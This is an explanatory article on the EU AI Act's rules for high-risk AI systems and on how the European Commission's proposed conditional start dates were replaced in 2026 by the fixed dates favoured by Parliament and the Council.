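# Fixed application dates for high-risk AI in the European Parliament's March 2026 position on the AI Act

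## High-risk AI in the AI Act and its original timetable

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without first being turned into national law. It bans a few AI practices and places few duties or none on most AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, because these can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies may put high-risk systems on the EU market only if the systems meet strict requirements.

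The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk rules were to start in August 2026 for some systems and in August 2027 for others. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to make the start depend on the availability of technical standards and other help with compliance. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted for two fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, replaced the original dates with these two.

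### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on either its intended use or the product it belongs to. The full wording is on the *Article 6* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use, based on the list in Annex III. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, part of a third-party guide to the Act, sums up the list in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. One example in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview is CV-sorting software for recruitment. This software is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, and a program that ranks documents in a company archive may run on the same model without being on the list. Systems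 classified as high-risk this way are known as stand-alone systems.

Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the article names four cases in which this can apply. The system may perform only a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, or do only preparatory work for an assessment. It may also look for patterns in earlier human decisions, provided it does not replace or influence them without proper human review. Software that renames and files incoming CVs could plausibly qualify for this exemption. A system that profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically, is always high-risk, so software that scores the applicants could not qualify. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and must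 register the system in an EU database.

Under Article 6(1), which deals with products, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A surgical robot is a medical device, and if it needs an outside assessment, an AI component that keeps the instruments away from healthy tissue meets both conditions. Billing software in the same robot does not meet the first condition, because a fault in it would not endanger anyone.

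These are the embedded systems, though the label is slightly loose. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) use "embedded" only for AI physically built into a product and "non-embedded" for AI that serves the product from outside, for instance from a server, but Article 6(1) covers both.

Annex I also has two parts, and the later date affects them differently. For products under Section A, which includes medical devices, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside those of the product law. For products under Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the 2024 text in a database of AI laws, lists the few articles that do. Most of them require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. A carmaker will therefore meet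 the requirements, if at all, through vehicle law and on that law's schedule.

### What Chapter III requires

The duties are in Chapter III of the Act and fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. When an employer uses a software company's CV-sorting software, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

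The provider must do most of the work. It must run a risk management system, which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes in *High-risk AI systems* as a continuous process over the system's whole life, with regular review. One obvious risk with CV-sorting software is that it rejects good candidates for reasons unrelated to the job. The data used to train, validate and test the system must meet quality criteria, and the provider must look for biases in the data and correct them. For example, ten years of one company's hiring decisions may reflect that company's prejudices. Before the first sale, the provider must also draw up technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements.

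The system must also be designed so that people can oversee it while it runs. A recruiter, for example, must be able to understand a ranking well enough to overrule it. The design must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must give the relevant accuracy figures in the accompanying documents. The provider also needs a quality management system, and after the sale it must keep monitoring how the product performs and report serious incidents.

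Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must use the system according to its instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Large companies that breach the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

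Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. An embedded system under Section A goes through the assessment that the product law already prescribes, with the AI requirements added. That can involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for such checks. For stand-alone systems, the provider normally does the assessment itself. Within Annex III, the Act provides for notified bodies only for biometric systems, so a provider of CV-sorting software assesses its own product.

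### Standards, common specifications and guidelines

Such an assessment is difficult to carry out because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure, and risk management without prescribing a method. This vagueness is deliberate. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has explained that since 1985 the EU has confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards.

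A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies, which for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC. The Commission names the legal requirements the standard should cover but does not write the standard. Its representatives attend the drafting as counsellors and observers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. Once the text is finished and acceptable, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

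Publication in the Journal creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard does not have to prove separately that its system meets the matching requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show that it does not. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following a standard on quality management, for example, does not create a presumption that a provider's training data meet the Act's requirements.

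Standards are voluntary, and a provider may show in some other way that its system complies. The late standards therefore did not legally prevent the high-risk rules from starting in August 2026. In practice, though, without a standard each provider has to work out what appropriate accuracy means for its product, document its reasoning, and hope that the authority agrees. In the amending law, the European Union gave the cost of this kind of work as a reason for moving the dates.

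Applying harmonised standards is voluntary, but it can determine whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Where neither exists, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

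*Article 41* allows the European Commission to adopt common specifications as a fallback when suitable standards are missing. These are technical rules that the Commission, rather than the standards bodies, writes and sets out in an implementing act. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards.

Commission guidelines have much less legal force. They explain, with examples, how the Commission interprets the Act, but they create no legal presumption. The newsletter datalawgy notes in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on the Act's meaning. They can still save a provider a great deal of work. The guidelines on Article 6, for instance, help providers determine whether a system is high-risk. A company that gets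 this wrong either spends money on duties it does not have or breaks the law without noticing. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines, but in July 2026 its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, open for public comment.

### Article 113 as the EU enacted it in 2024

An EU law usually has more than one starting date. Once the law enters into force, courts and authorities have to take it into account, and only another law can change it. But each duty in it binds only from that duty's date of application. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, says the gap is meant to give time to prepare.

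In the AI Act both kinds of date are in Article 113, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* has the wording from 2024. The Act was to enter into force on the twentieth day after its publication, which came on 12 July 2024, hence 1 August. The general date of application was 2 August 2026. Three exceptions followed:

- The general provisions and the prohibitions applied early, from 2 February 2025.
- The rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties applied from 2 August 2025.
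- Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" were to apply from 2 August 2027.

Stand-alone systems do not appear in this list because they had no date of their own and fell under the general one, while embedded systems got an extra year. The timetable sensibly placed the rules on notified bodies a year before the duties for which providers might need such a body, and the deadline for the guidelines on Article 6 six months before the first high-risk duties. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. The plan depended on the notified bodies, guidelines, authorities and standards all being in place on time.

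Until the date of application, a company selling CV-sorting software with no risk management breaks no rule in Chapter III. Under Article 111(2) of the 2024 text, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, with a separate deadline in August 2030. A later date of application gives providers more time. If the cut-off moves with it, as it since has, every product launched in the meantime can also stay on sale under the old conditions, as long as its design does not change significantly.

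### How the EU amends a law

Changing a date in Article 113 requires a new law, made through the same procedure as the original Act. The Commission first proposes a text, which it did on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each adopt a negotiating position, a set of amendments to the proposal. Parliament's vote of 26 March 2026 set its negotiating position but did not change the Act. Parliament and the Council then negotiate a common text in the trilogue, with the Commission taking part. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the main compromises to May 2026. Both institutions must then formally approve the same wording, which Parliament did on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed the law on 8 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the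 AI Act* (2026) records that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The old date for stand-alone systems remained law until then, and their rules would have begun to apply six days later.

The new dates, which also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, postpone the duties for the two groups by different amounts. The amending law's recital gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties without separating the groups. This can be misleading, because Article 113 set the date for embedded systems a year later.

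| High-risk AI system | Original date of application | Current date of application | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone (Article 6(2), Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Embedded (Article 6(1), Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

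## The Commission's November 2025 proposal for conditional dates

### The 2025 campaign for a pause

Pressure to postpone the high-risk rules grew about a year before they were due to start. In June 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause. That month, the Commission said it was open to one if the compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

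On 3 July the heads of 46 companies sent the Commission an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* names Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission was unwilling, at that stage, to consider a general grace period. The rules for general-purpose models started to apply on schedule in August, so only the high-risk part of the request was still open.

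In September, Mario Draghi proposed pausing the AI Act's high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had written the 2024 report on competitiveness that the Commission cites as a reason for simplifying EU law.

Draghi and the company heads had doubts about the rules themselves, while smaller firms had a narrower complaint about timing. EAIF (2025), writing on behalf of AI start-ups, pointed out that even standards published in the first half of 2026 would leave providers only a couple of months before the August deadline. The Commission based its proposal on the timing argument, leaving the requirements for high-risk systems largely unchanged but changing when they would start.

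Consumer associations and other NGOs opposed any delay, as did some citizens and standards bodies. They told the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A firm that had prepared early would have spent money that its competitors could now hold back. Shortly before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions published a letter demanding that the Commission stop any attempt to reopen the Act. A European Union briefing for members of Parliament records both the letter and the sharp split in opinion that followed.

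### The Commission's reasons and its estimate of savings

The Commission gave two main reasons for moving the dates. The standards bodies had missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, and many member states had missed the deadline at the start of that month for naming supervisory authorities. In the proposal's recitals, the Commission argued that these delays could raise costs so much that keeping the original date was no longer justified.

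The evidence for the proposal came mostly from consultations, which the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) summarises. In the largest relevant consultation, 62 of the roughly 80 AI developers that answered (77.5%) named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools as a main obstacle. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, only 18% named access to standards and guidance as a difficulty, while 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied to them. A later date does little for firms unsure which rules apply to them unless the Commission uses the time to publish clear guidelines.

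The Commission estimated that the timing change would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. The calculation is simple enough to follow:

- In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had put the total cost of the high-risk duties for providers at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Both figures assumed that harmonised standards existed.
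- From a survey in September 2025, it estimated that costs would be 34% higher without standards.
- It multiplied the two: 34% of €200 million is €68 million, and 34% of €600 million is €204 million.

The 34% figure is the least reliable part. The survey went to signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and drew 44 responses. Of the companies that answered a question about how much more they would pay without standards, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The rest could not give a figure. These shares are multiples of one fifteenth, so 15 or 30 companies must have answered the question.

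The Commission does not explain how it averaged the answers. The result is exactly 34% if the three groups count as 80%, 65% and 35% and respondents who gave no figure count as expecting no increase. If those respondents are left out, the average is about 57%. However, the respondents were companies with an interest in a later date, and nearly half had more than 750 employees. The true figure could therefore be well above or below the estimate.

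The saving also depends on the standards being ready when the rules start. If the rules started on a long-stop date before the standards were ready, providers would still pay the extra cost, but later.

The Commission estimated that the AI proposal as a whole would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The largest saving, €222.75 million, was unrelated to the dates and would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The figure of up to €5 billion by 2029 that circulated at the time comes from the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) and covers the whole package of digital laws presented that day.

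None of these estimates includes a monetary value for the protection that people would go without during the delay. The Commission accepted that later application could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, a think tank analysis, criticises the cost estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and warns that the missing assessment makes the changes vulnerable to legal challenge.

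For the timing change in particular, it is hard to accept that there were no options to compare, since fixed dates were an obvious alternative. According to the briefing for Parliament, the EU's own guidance requires an impact assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between policies.

### How the conditional dates would have worked

The Commission proposed adding a point (d) to Article 113. The point covered the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers.

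Under point (d), the Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III" were available. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems 6 months after that decision and to embedded systems 12 months after it.

The Commission also proposed long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. For each group, the rules would apply from the end of the transition period or from the long-stop date, whichever came first. If the Commission adopted no decision, they would apply from the long-stop date.

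| Commission's decision | Rules apply to stand-alone systems | Rules apply to embedded systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (long-stop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (long-stop) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop) |
| None | 2 December 2027 (long-stop) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop) |

A decision on 1 December 2026 would have delayed the rules by about ten months from the original date for stand-alone systems and about four months for embedded ones. A decision on or after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference for stand-alone systems, because the rules would have applied to them from the long-stop date of 2 December 2027 anyway. It could still have brought forward the date for embedded systems if made before 2 August 2027.

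The Commission justified the separate dates as consistent with the difference in the original timetable. But the proposal shortened the gap from 12 months to 6 months if there was an early decision, or to 8 months under the long-stop dates.

The proposal also tied the exemption for products already on the market to the new dates. According to the recitals, selling one unit before the rules applied would exempt later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer that had sold a single surgical robot by then could have kept selling identical robots without meeting the new requirements. The Commission's decision would therefore also have determined which products were exempt.

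### Planning for an unknown date

The argument for conditional dates is that companies should not have to comply with rules before they have usable instructions for doing so. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized firms, supported the link to standards and guidance for this reason. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start even later, one year after the standards were in place. Conditional dates also had an advantage for people affected by high-risk systems, because the rules could start before the end of 2027 if the standards and guidance were ready.

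However, the long-stop dates weakened the link considerably. If the standards were still missing on 2 December 2027, a provider of stand-alone systems would have to comply without them. The condition could make the rules apply earlier than the long-stop dates, but not later. A company that wanted as much time as possible was therefore better off with the same two dates fixed in law. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for this.

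Fixed dates also make planning easier. Suppose a provider of CV-sorting software needs a year to set up risk management, check its training data and write its documentation. If it waits for the Commission's decision, it will have only six months and will be late. If it starts earlier, it may have to work without finished standards, which is the extra expense the proposal was meant to avoid. It could also plan for the long-stop date, but then it would not be ready if an early decision made the rules apply sooner.

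In December 2025, the law firm William Fry told clients in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards would be ready, when the Commission would adopt its decision, or whether the proposal would become law. It advised them to keep working towards compliance. The proposal therefore initially changed very little for a careful company, since the date in force was still 2 August 2026.

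Companies could probably have partly anticipated a decision, because they can follow the drafting of standards and see when the Commission cites one in the Official Journal. They would also have had at least six months' notice. But six months is short for a company that has to redesign a product, and even a well-informed guess about a decision is a poor basis for signing contracts with customers or booking a notified body.

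### An undefined test in the Commission's hands

The proposed article did not define "adequate". The recital said only that the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The condition could have been read strictly, as requiring standards for every high-risk requirement, or loosely, so that guidelines alone could have been enough, although following guidelines creates no presumption of conformity. William Fry took the text to mean that adequate harmonised standards had to be in place, while the briefing for Parliament described the condition as standards or other tools. Depending on the interpretation, the application date could easily have differed by a year.

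The condition also did not cover all the reasons for the delay. The Commission had justified the delay partly by the late establishment of national authorities and notified bodies, which carry out outside assessments, but the measures listed in the recital were all documents. The Commission could have found them adequate while a medical device manufacturer still could not find a notified body with free capacity. It was also to adopt a single decision for the whole of Chapter III, so the rules could not have begun to apply to one kind of product alone, even if good standards for it were ready.

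Under the proposed article, the Commission would have judged the measures itself, and neither Parliament nor the Council would have had a say in the decision. The article set no deadline for an assessment and did not require the Commission to explain why it had not yet acted. Because the Commission also writes some of the measures, it could have postponed duties by finishing the guidelines that explain them late. The long-stop dates limited any delay, but until then the Commission's own work and judgement would have largely determined when duties adopted by Parliament and the Council began to apply.

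This arrangement is defensible because the Commission took part in the standards process and was well placed to know when the standards were usable. It could still have assessed this under clearer rules, such as a list of the standards that had to be available and a fixed date for the assessment.

### Official opinions on the mechanism

The EU's data protection authorities were the most critical of the official bodies. The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* on 20 January 2026. They accepted that some of the reasons for a delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. But they were concerned about a delay's effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly, and they asked whether a "moveable deadline" would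 undermine legal certainty.

The EDPB and EDPS did not answer that question or ask for fixed dates. They suggested that Parliament and the Council consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. This makes some sense, because a provider can explain what its system is for without an agreed method of measuring bias. It would be harder to keep the date for the accuracy figures that must accompany a system, since these depend on an agreed measure. In their press release, they also urged lawmakers to keep any delay as short as possible (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

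The authorities also objected that moving the cut-off for exempting older products from August 2026 to December 2027 would let more high-risk systems stay outside the rules. They recalled opposing this exemption as early as 2021. December 2027 was the latest possible cut-off for stand-alone systems under the proposal, though an earlier decision by the Commission would have brought it forward. The cut-off for embedded systems could have been as late as August 2028.

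By contrast, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups, supported linking the dates to the standards in its opinion of 18 March 2026. EESC's *Digital Omnibus* also calls for the dates to depend on the capacity of notified bodies, a condition the Commission had left out. This would have addressed the problem of manufacturers having a standard but no one to assess their product. It would also have made the starting date harder to predict, because capacity varies between countries and types of product. In its reply to the committee, the European Commission (2026) confirmed that the extension was meant to align the duties with the availability of standards and other support tools.

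The EESC's support came too late to save the mechanism. Niestadt (2026) records in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Council had settled on fixed dates five days before the EESC's opinion, and that two committees of Parliament did the same on the day of the opinion. The Council and the committees kept the Commission's long-stop dates but dropped the decision that could have brought them forward, as did the full Parliament on 26 March.

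## Parliament's March 2026 amendments for fixed dates

### Who first proposed fixing the dates

The Commission had proposed both dates in Parliament's position as long-stop dates. Parliament removed the Commission decision that could have made the rules apply earlier. The Presidency of the Council had suggested the same change more than two weeks before Parliament's committees had a draft.

Cyprus held the Council of the EU's rotating six-month Presidency in the first half of 2026, so it chaired the governments' talks and drafted their compromise texts. In the Council's *Omnibus VII* (2026), an explanatory note of 23 January, the Presidency proposed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing "legal certainty and predictability for the market". Three days later, Bertuzzi's *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* (2026) reported that the text would remove the Commission's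 ability to trigger the duties early.

Parliament had only just chosen its rapporteurs, the members who draft a committee's report and lead the negotiations on it. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) named them on 19 January. They were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, for the Internal Market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, for the Civil Liberties committee. McNamara also co-chaired Parliament's working group on implementing the AI Act. A timeline from Mondaq (2026) dates their draft report to 9 February, 17 days after the Presidency's note. The draft had the same two dates as the note and gave the same reason for them in almost the same words.

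PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) presents the fixed dates as the rapporteurs' own answer to the Commission. The order of events makes it more likely that they followed the Council, although they could also have got the idea from trade associations, which were lobbying for fixed dates at the same time. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, clearly borrowed from the Council. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*, he tabled amendments that used the Council's wording of 23 January.

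### The draft report and the competing amendments

The rapporteurs gave the same reasons for a delay as the Commission had. According to PPC Land, they considered a postponement necessary because of "the delayed preparation of standards" and because guidelines, supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were also late. Their amendment 6 replaced the conditional timing with the two dates. Amendment 7 added that the Commission should have compliance support in place in time to avoid a further delay.

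Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* found that the draft made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal and remarked that Parliament had been more incisive in the past. On timing, this is half right. The rapporteurs took a significant power away from the Commission but accepted the longest delay it had asked for.

Other members tabled several hundred amendments, and some of these would have produced a very different timetable. The European Outdoor Group summarises the main ones on timing:

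| Amendment | Stand-alone systems | Embedded systems |
|---|---|---|
| 23–26 (Voss) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 95 | Original date, except for duties that depend on technical standards | Same principle |
| 96 and 399 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| 97 | Later if the necessary guidelines or standards are missing | Same principle |
| 402 | 1 December 2026 | No separate date in the summary |

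Amendment 402 would have cut the delay for stand-alone systems from 16 months to 4. Amendments 96 and 399 would have extended it to 24 months, so that the rules applied to both groups of systems at the same time. FESI, the European sporting goods federation, wanted a single date and had sent members a draft text. It reported that amendment 399 matched that text exactly.

Amendment 95 came closest to the suggestion of the EDPB and EDPS, the data protection authorities, that some duties should keep their original date. An employer does not need a technical standard to follow the instructions for its CV-sorting software or to put a competent recruiter in charge of it. But the amendment would have required someone to decide, for every duty in Chapter III, whether it needs a standard, and many are hard to classify. Without a standard, for example, a provider can describe its risk management in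 the technical documentation but cannot be sure that an authority will find the risk management good enough.

Amendment 97 would have protected companies if standards were late, but it would also have brought back the uncertain starting date that the rapporteurs were trying to remove.

### The votes of 18 and 26 March

The two committees adopted their joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, says the delay is needed because key standards might not be final by 2 August 2026, and that fixed dates are meant to provide "predictability and legal certainty".

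Kokalari said that companies needed clarity on whether they were high-risk, and that Europe should not punish companies for adding innovative AI features to safe products. Fixed dates do little to address the first concern, because a company unsure whether its product is high-risk needs guidelines more than a date. McNamara was glad to have found a compromise acceptable to a majority and "at least the centrist parties". The only measure McNamara singled out was a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake intimate images of real people.

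On 26 March the full Parliament adopted the position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The vote covered the entire package, including the nudifier ban and a deadline of 2 November 2026 for watermarking AI-generated content. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the 569 wanted the fixed dates and how many accepted them in return for something else.

The European Union's announcement of the result gives only vote totals, not a breakdown by political group. The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, and Renew, presumably the centrist parties McNamara meant, hold about 400 of Parliament's 720 seats. Even if all their members voted in favour, at least 160 votes must have come from other groups.

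The opponents' reasons are harder to establish because Parliament's press releases quote only the two rapporteurs. Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes more generally that reopening the AI Act to simplify parts of it could upset the balance of the compromise that Parliament and the Council reached after long negotiations. A member who had accepted weaker rules elsewhere in exchange for strict duties on high-risk systems could reasonably object to waiting another 16 months for those duties.

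After the vote, Parliament sent the file back to the committees instead of closing its first reading, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. This is the usual way to open a trilogue. It let the rapporteurs negotiate with the Council on the basis of the amendments and return later with an agreed text. Parliament's position of 16 June then replaced the March amendments (wording in European Parliament, 2026).

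### What Parliament changed in Article 113

The amendments, numbered P10_TA(2026)0098, also appear in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a four-column table in which the negotiators set out the Commission's proposal, the two negotiating positions and the draft agreement.

Parliament deleted three parts of the Commission's point (d): the decision that would have started the rules, the waiting periods of 6 and 12 months, and the clause that would have applied if the Commission made no decision. Under the remaining text, the first three sections of Chapter III apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to embedded systems from 2 August 2028. A provider of CV-sorting software could now work out its starting date without knowing how standards were progressing.

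Parliament's amendment was intended to create legal certainty, but if enacted unchanged, it would have left Article 113 with two dates for embedded systems, a year apart. Point (c) of that article in the 2024 Act already sets 2 August 2027 as the date for Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations. Like the Commission, Parliament added its point (d) without deleting point (c). Recital 22 makes clear that Parliament meant the later date, so a court would probably have read it that way.

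The date also mattered less for embedded systems than it seems to, because Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly.

#### The exemption for Article 6(5)

Parliament excluded one provision, Article 6(5), from the delay. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission's proposal would have postponed this paragraph along with providers' duties because it is in the first section of Chapter III.

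Parliament's exemption keeps Article 6(5) under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. Without it, a provider could have learned only on 2 December 2027 that its software was high-risk, with no time to check its training data or write its technical documentation.

The exemption is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the Commission will finish the guidelines. The Commission had already missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 when Parliament voted, and Parliament did not set a new one in Article 113. Other EU institutions and member states can take the Commission to the Court of Justice for failing to act, but a judgment would probably come too late to help a company preparing for December 2027. The exemption mainly stops the Commission from arguing that it has no duty to finish the guidelines until the rules apply.

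#### Recitals 22 and 22a

In recital 22, Parliament kept the Commission's explanation that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made the original date too costly. It replaced the description of the conditional mechanism with a statement that the obligations are postponed to the two dates.

Under the new Recital 22a, the Commission "should ensure that measures in support of compliance" with the first three sections of Chapter III "are in place in due time". The stated purposes are to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays.

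The recital is a weak instruction because recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves, and "in due time" could mean a year or a week before the rules start. The Commission also cannot ensure that the standards are ready, since CEN and CENELEC write them. If the standards are late, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead, but Parliament set no deadline for doing so.

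Under the conditional mechanism in the Commission's proposal, a lack of compliance support would have delayed the start of the rules, but only until the long-stop dates. In Parliament's text, the rules start on fixed dates whether or not that support is ready. Parliament moved the link between support and duties from a binding article to a non-binding recital.

### The Council's position of 13 March

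Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reports that the member states' ambassadors to the EU adopted the Council's position on 13 March. Parliament's committees voted five days later. A press release reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, gives the same two dates and describes the two groups as stand-alone systems and systems embedded in products.

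Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, explains that both institutions turned the Commission's backstops into the actual application dates. The remaining differences concerned the drafting and the support for companies:

| | Parliament, 26 March | Council, 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded systems | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
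| Commission decision that starts the rules | Removed | Removed |
| Duty to issue guidelines under Article 6(5) | Exempt from the delay | Delayed with the other rules |
| Old date for embedded systems in point (c) | Left in place | Replaced |
| Compliance support, in the recitals | The Commission should have it in place in due time | Its timely availability is "important" |

The Council's sentence on compliance support dates from February. According to the Presidency's note on its second draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the addition was meant to re-emphasise the importance of timely support. The sentence is weaker than Parliament's recital because it does not specify who should provide that support.

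Some governments had noticed the same problem with guidelines as Parliament. In comments on the second draft, which the European Union compiled in early March, Denmark welcomed the "definitive deadlines" but called it an omission to postpone the guidance along with the rules, and asked for guidance at least six months before the rules apply. Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty.

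Denmark got part of the lead time it wanted for one document, the Commission's guidance on the plans that providers of high-risk systems must have for monitoring their products after sale. The second draft set the deadline for this guidance on the day the rules for stand-alone systems would start. The Presidency's third draft moved it three months earlier, to 2 September 2027, according to another note with the same title, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Denmark had asked for six months. Because the new deadline is in an article, it is firmer than anything in recital 22a.

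In its January note, the Presidency also wanted to make clear that the delay would not cover a permission that helps providers test for bias. To find out whether CV-sorting software treats ethnic groups differently, a provider may need to process data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally forbids. The 2024 Act allows this under strict conditions, but in an article of Chapter III that was due for postponement. The Commission had proposed moving the permission to a new Article 4a, outside that chapter. According to the Council of the EU, the reason for keeping Article 4a out of the delay was to let companies test for bias while they prepared.

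### What the fixed dates gained

Fixed dates make planning easier because a company no longer has to guess whether an early decision will bring the rules forward. It can work backwards from 2 December 2027 to decide when to begin checking its data, and it can promise customers a compliant product by a certain day.

Fixed dates also removed a conflict of interest, since the Commission would have judged support measures that it partly wrote itself. Parliament and the Council put the decision about when their law applies back into the law itself. Even people who wanted the rules to start soon have good reason to prefer fixed dates, because an open-ended test can delay the start as easily as bring it forward.

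Not all companies preferred the certainty of fixed dates. In March 2026 the German AI association, KIBV (2026), still listed "conditional commencement mechanisms" among the meaningful steps in the proposal, two months after the Presidency had suggested removing them. For a small provider that cannot afford to develop its own method of measuring accuracy, a link to standards may be more useful than a known date, although the Commission's mechanism offered that protection only until the long-stop date.

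### What they cost

Fixed dates provided certainty, but they meant the rules could no longer start early. The earliest possible start under the Commission's mechanism would have required it to become law on 27 July 2026, when the amending law entered into force, and the Commission to confirm that same day that support was available. The rules would then have applied to stand-alone systems from late January 2027 and to embedded systems from late July 2027. The fixed dates are about ten months later than that for stand-alone systems and a year later for embedded ones.

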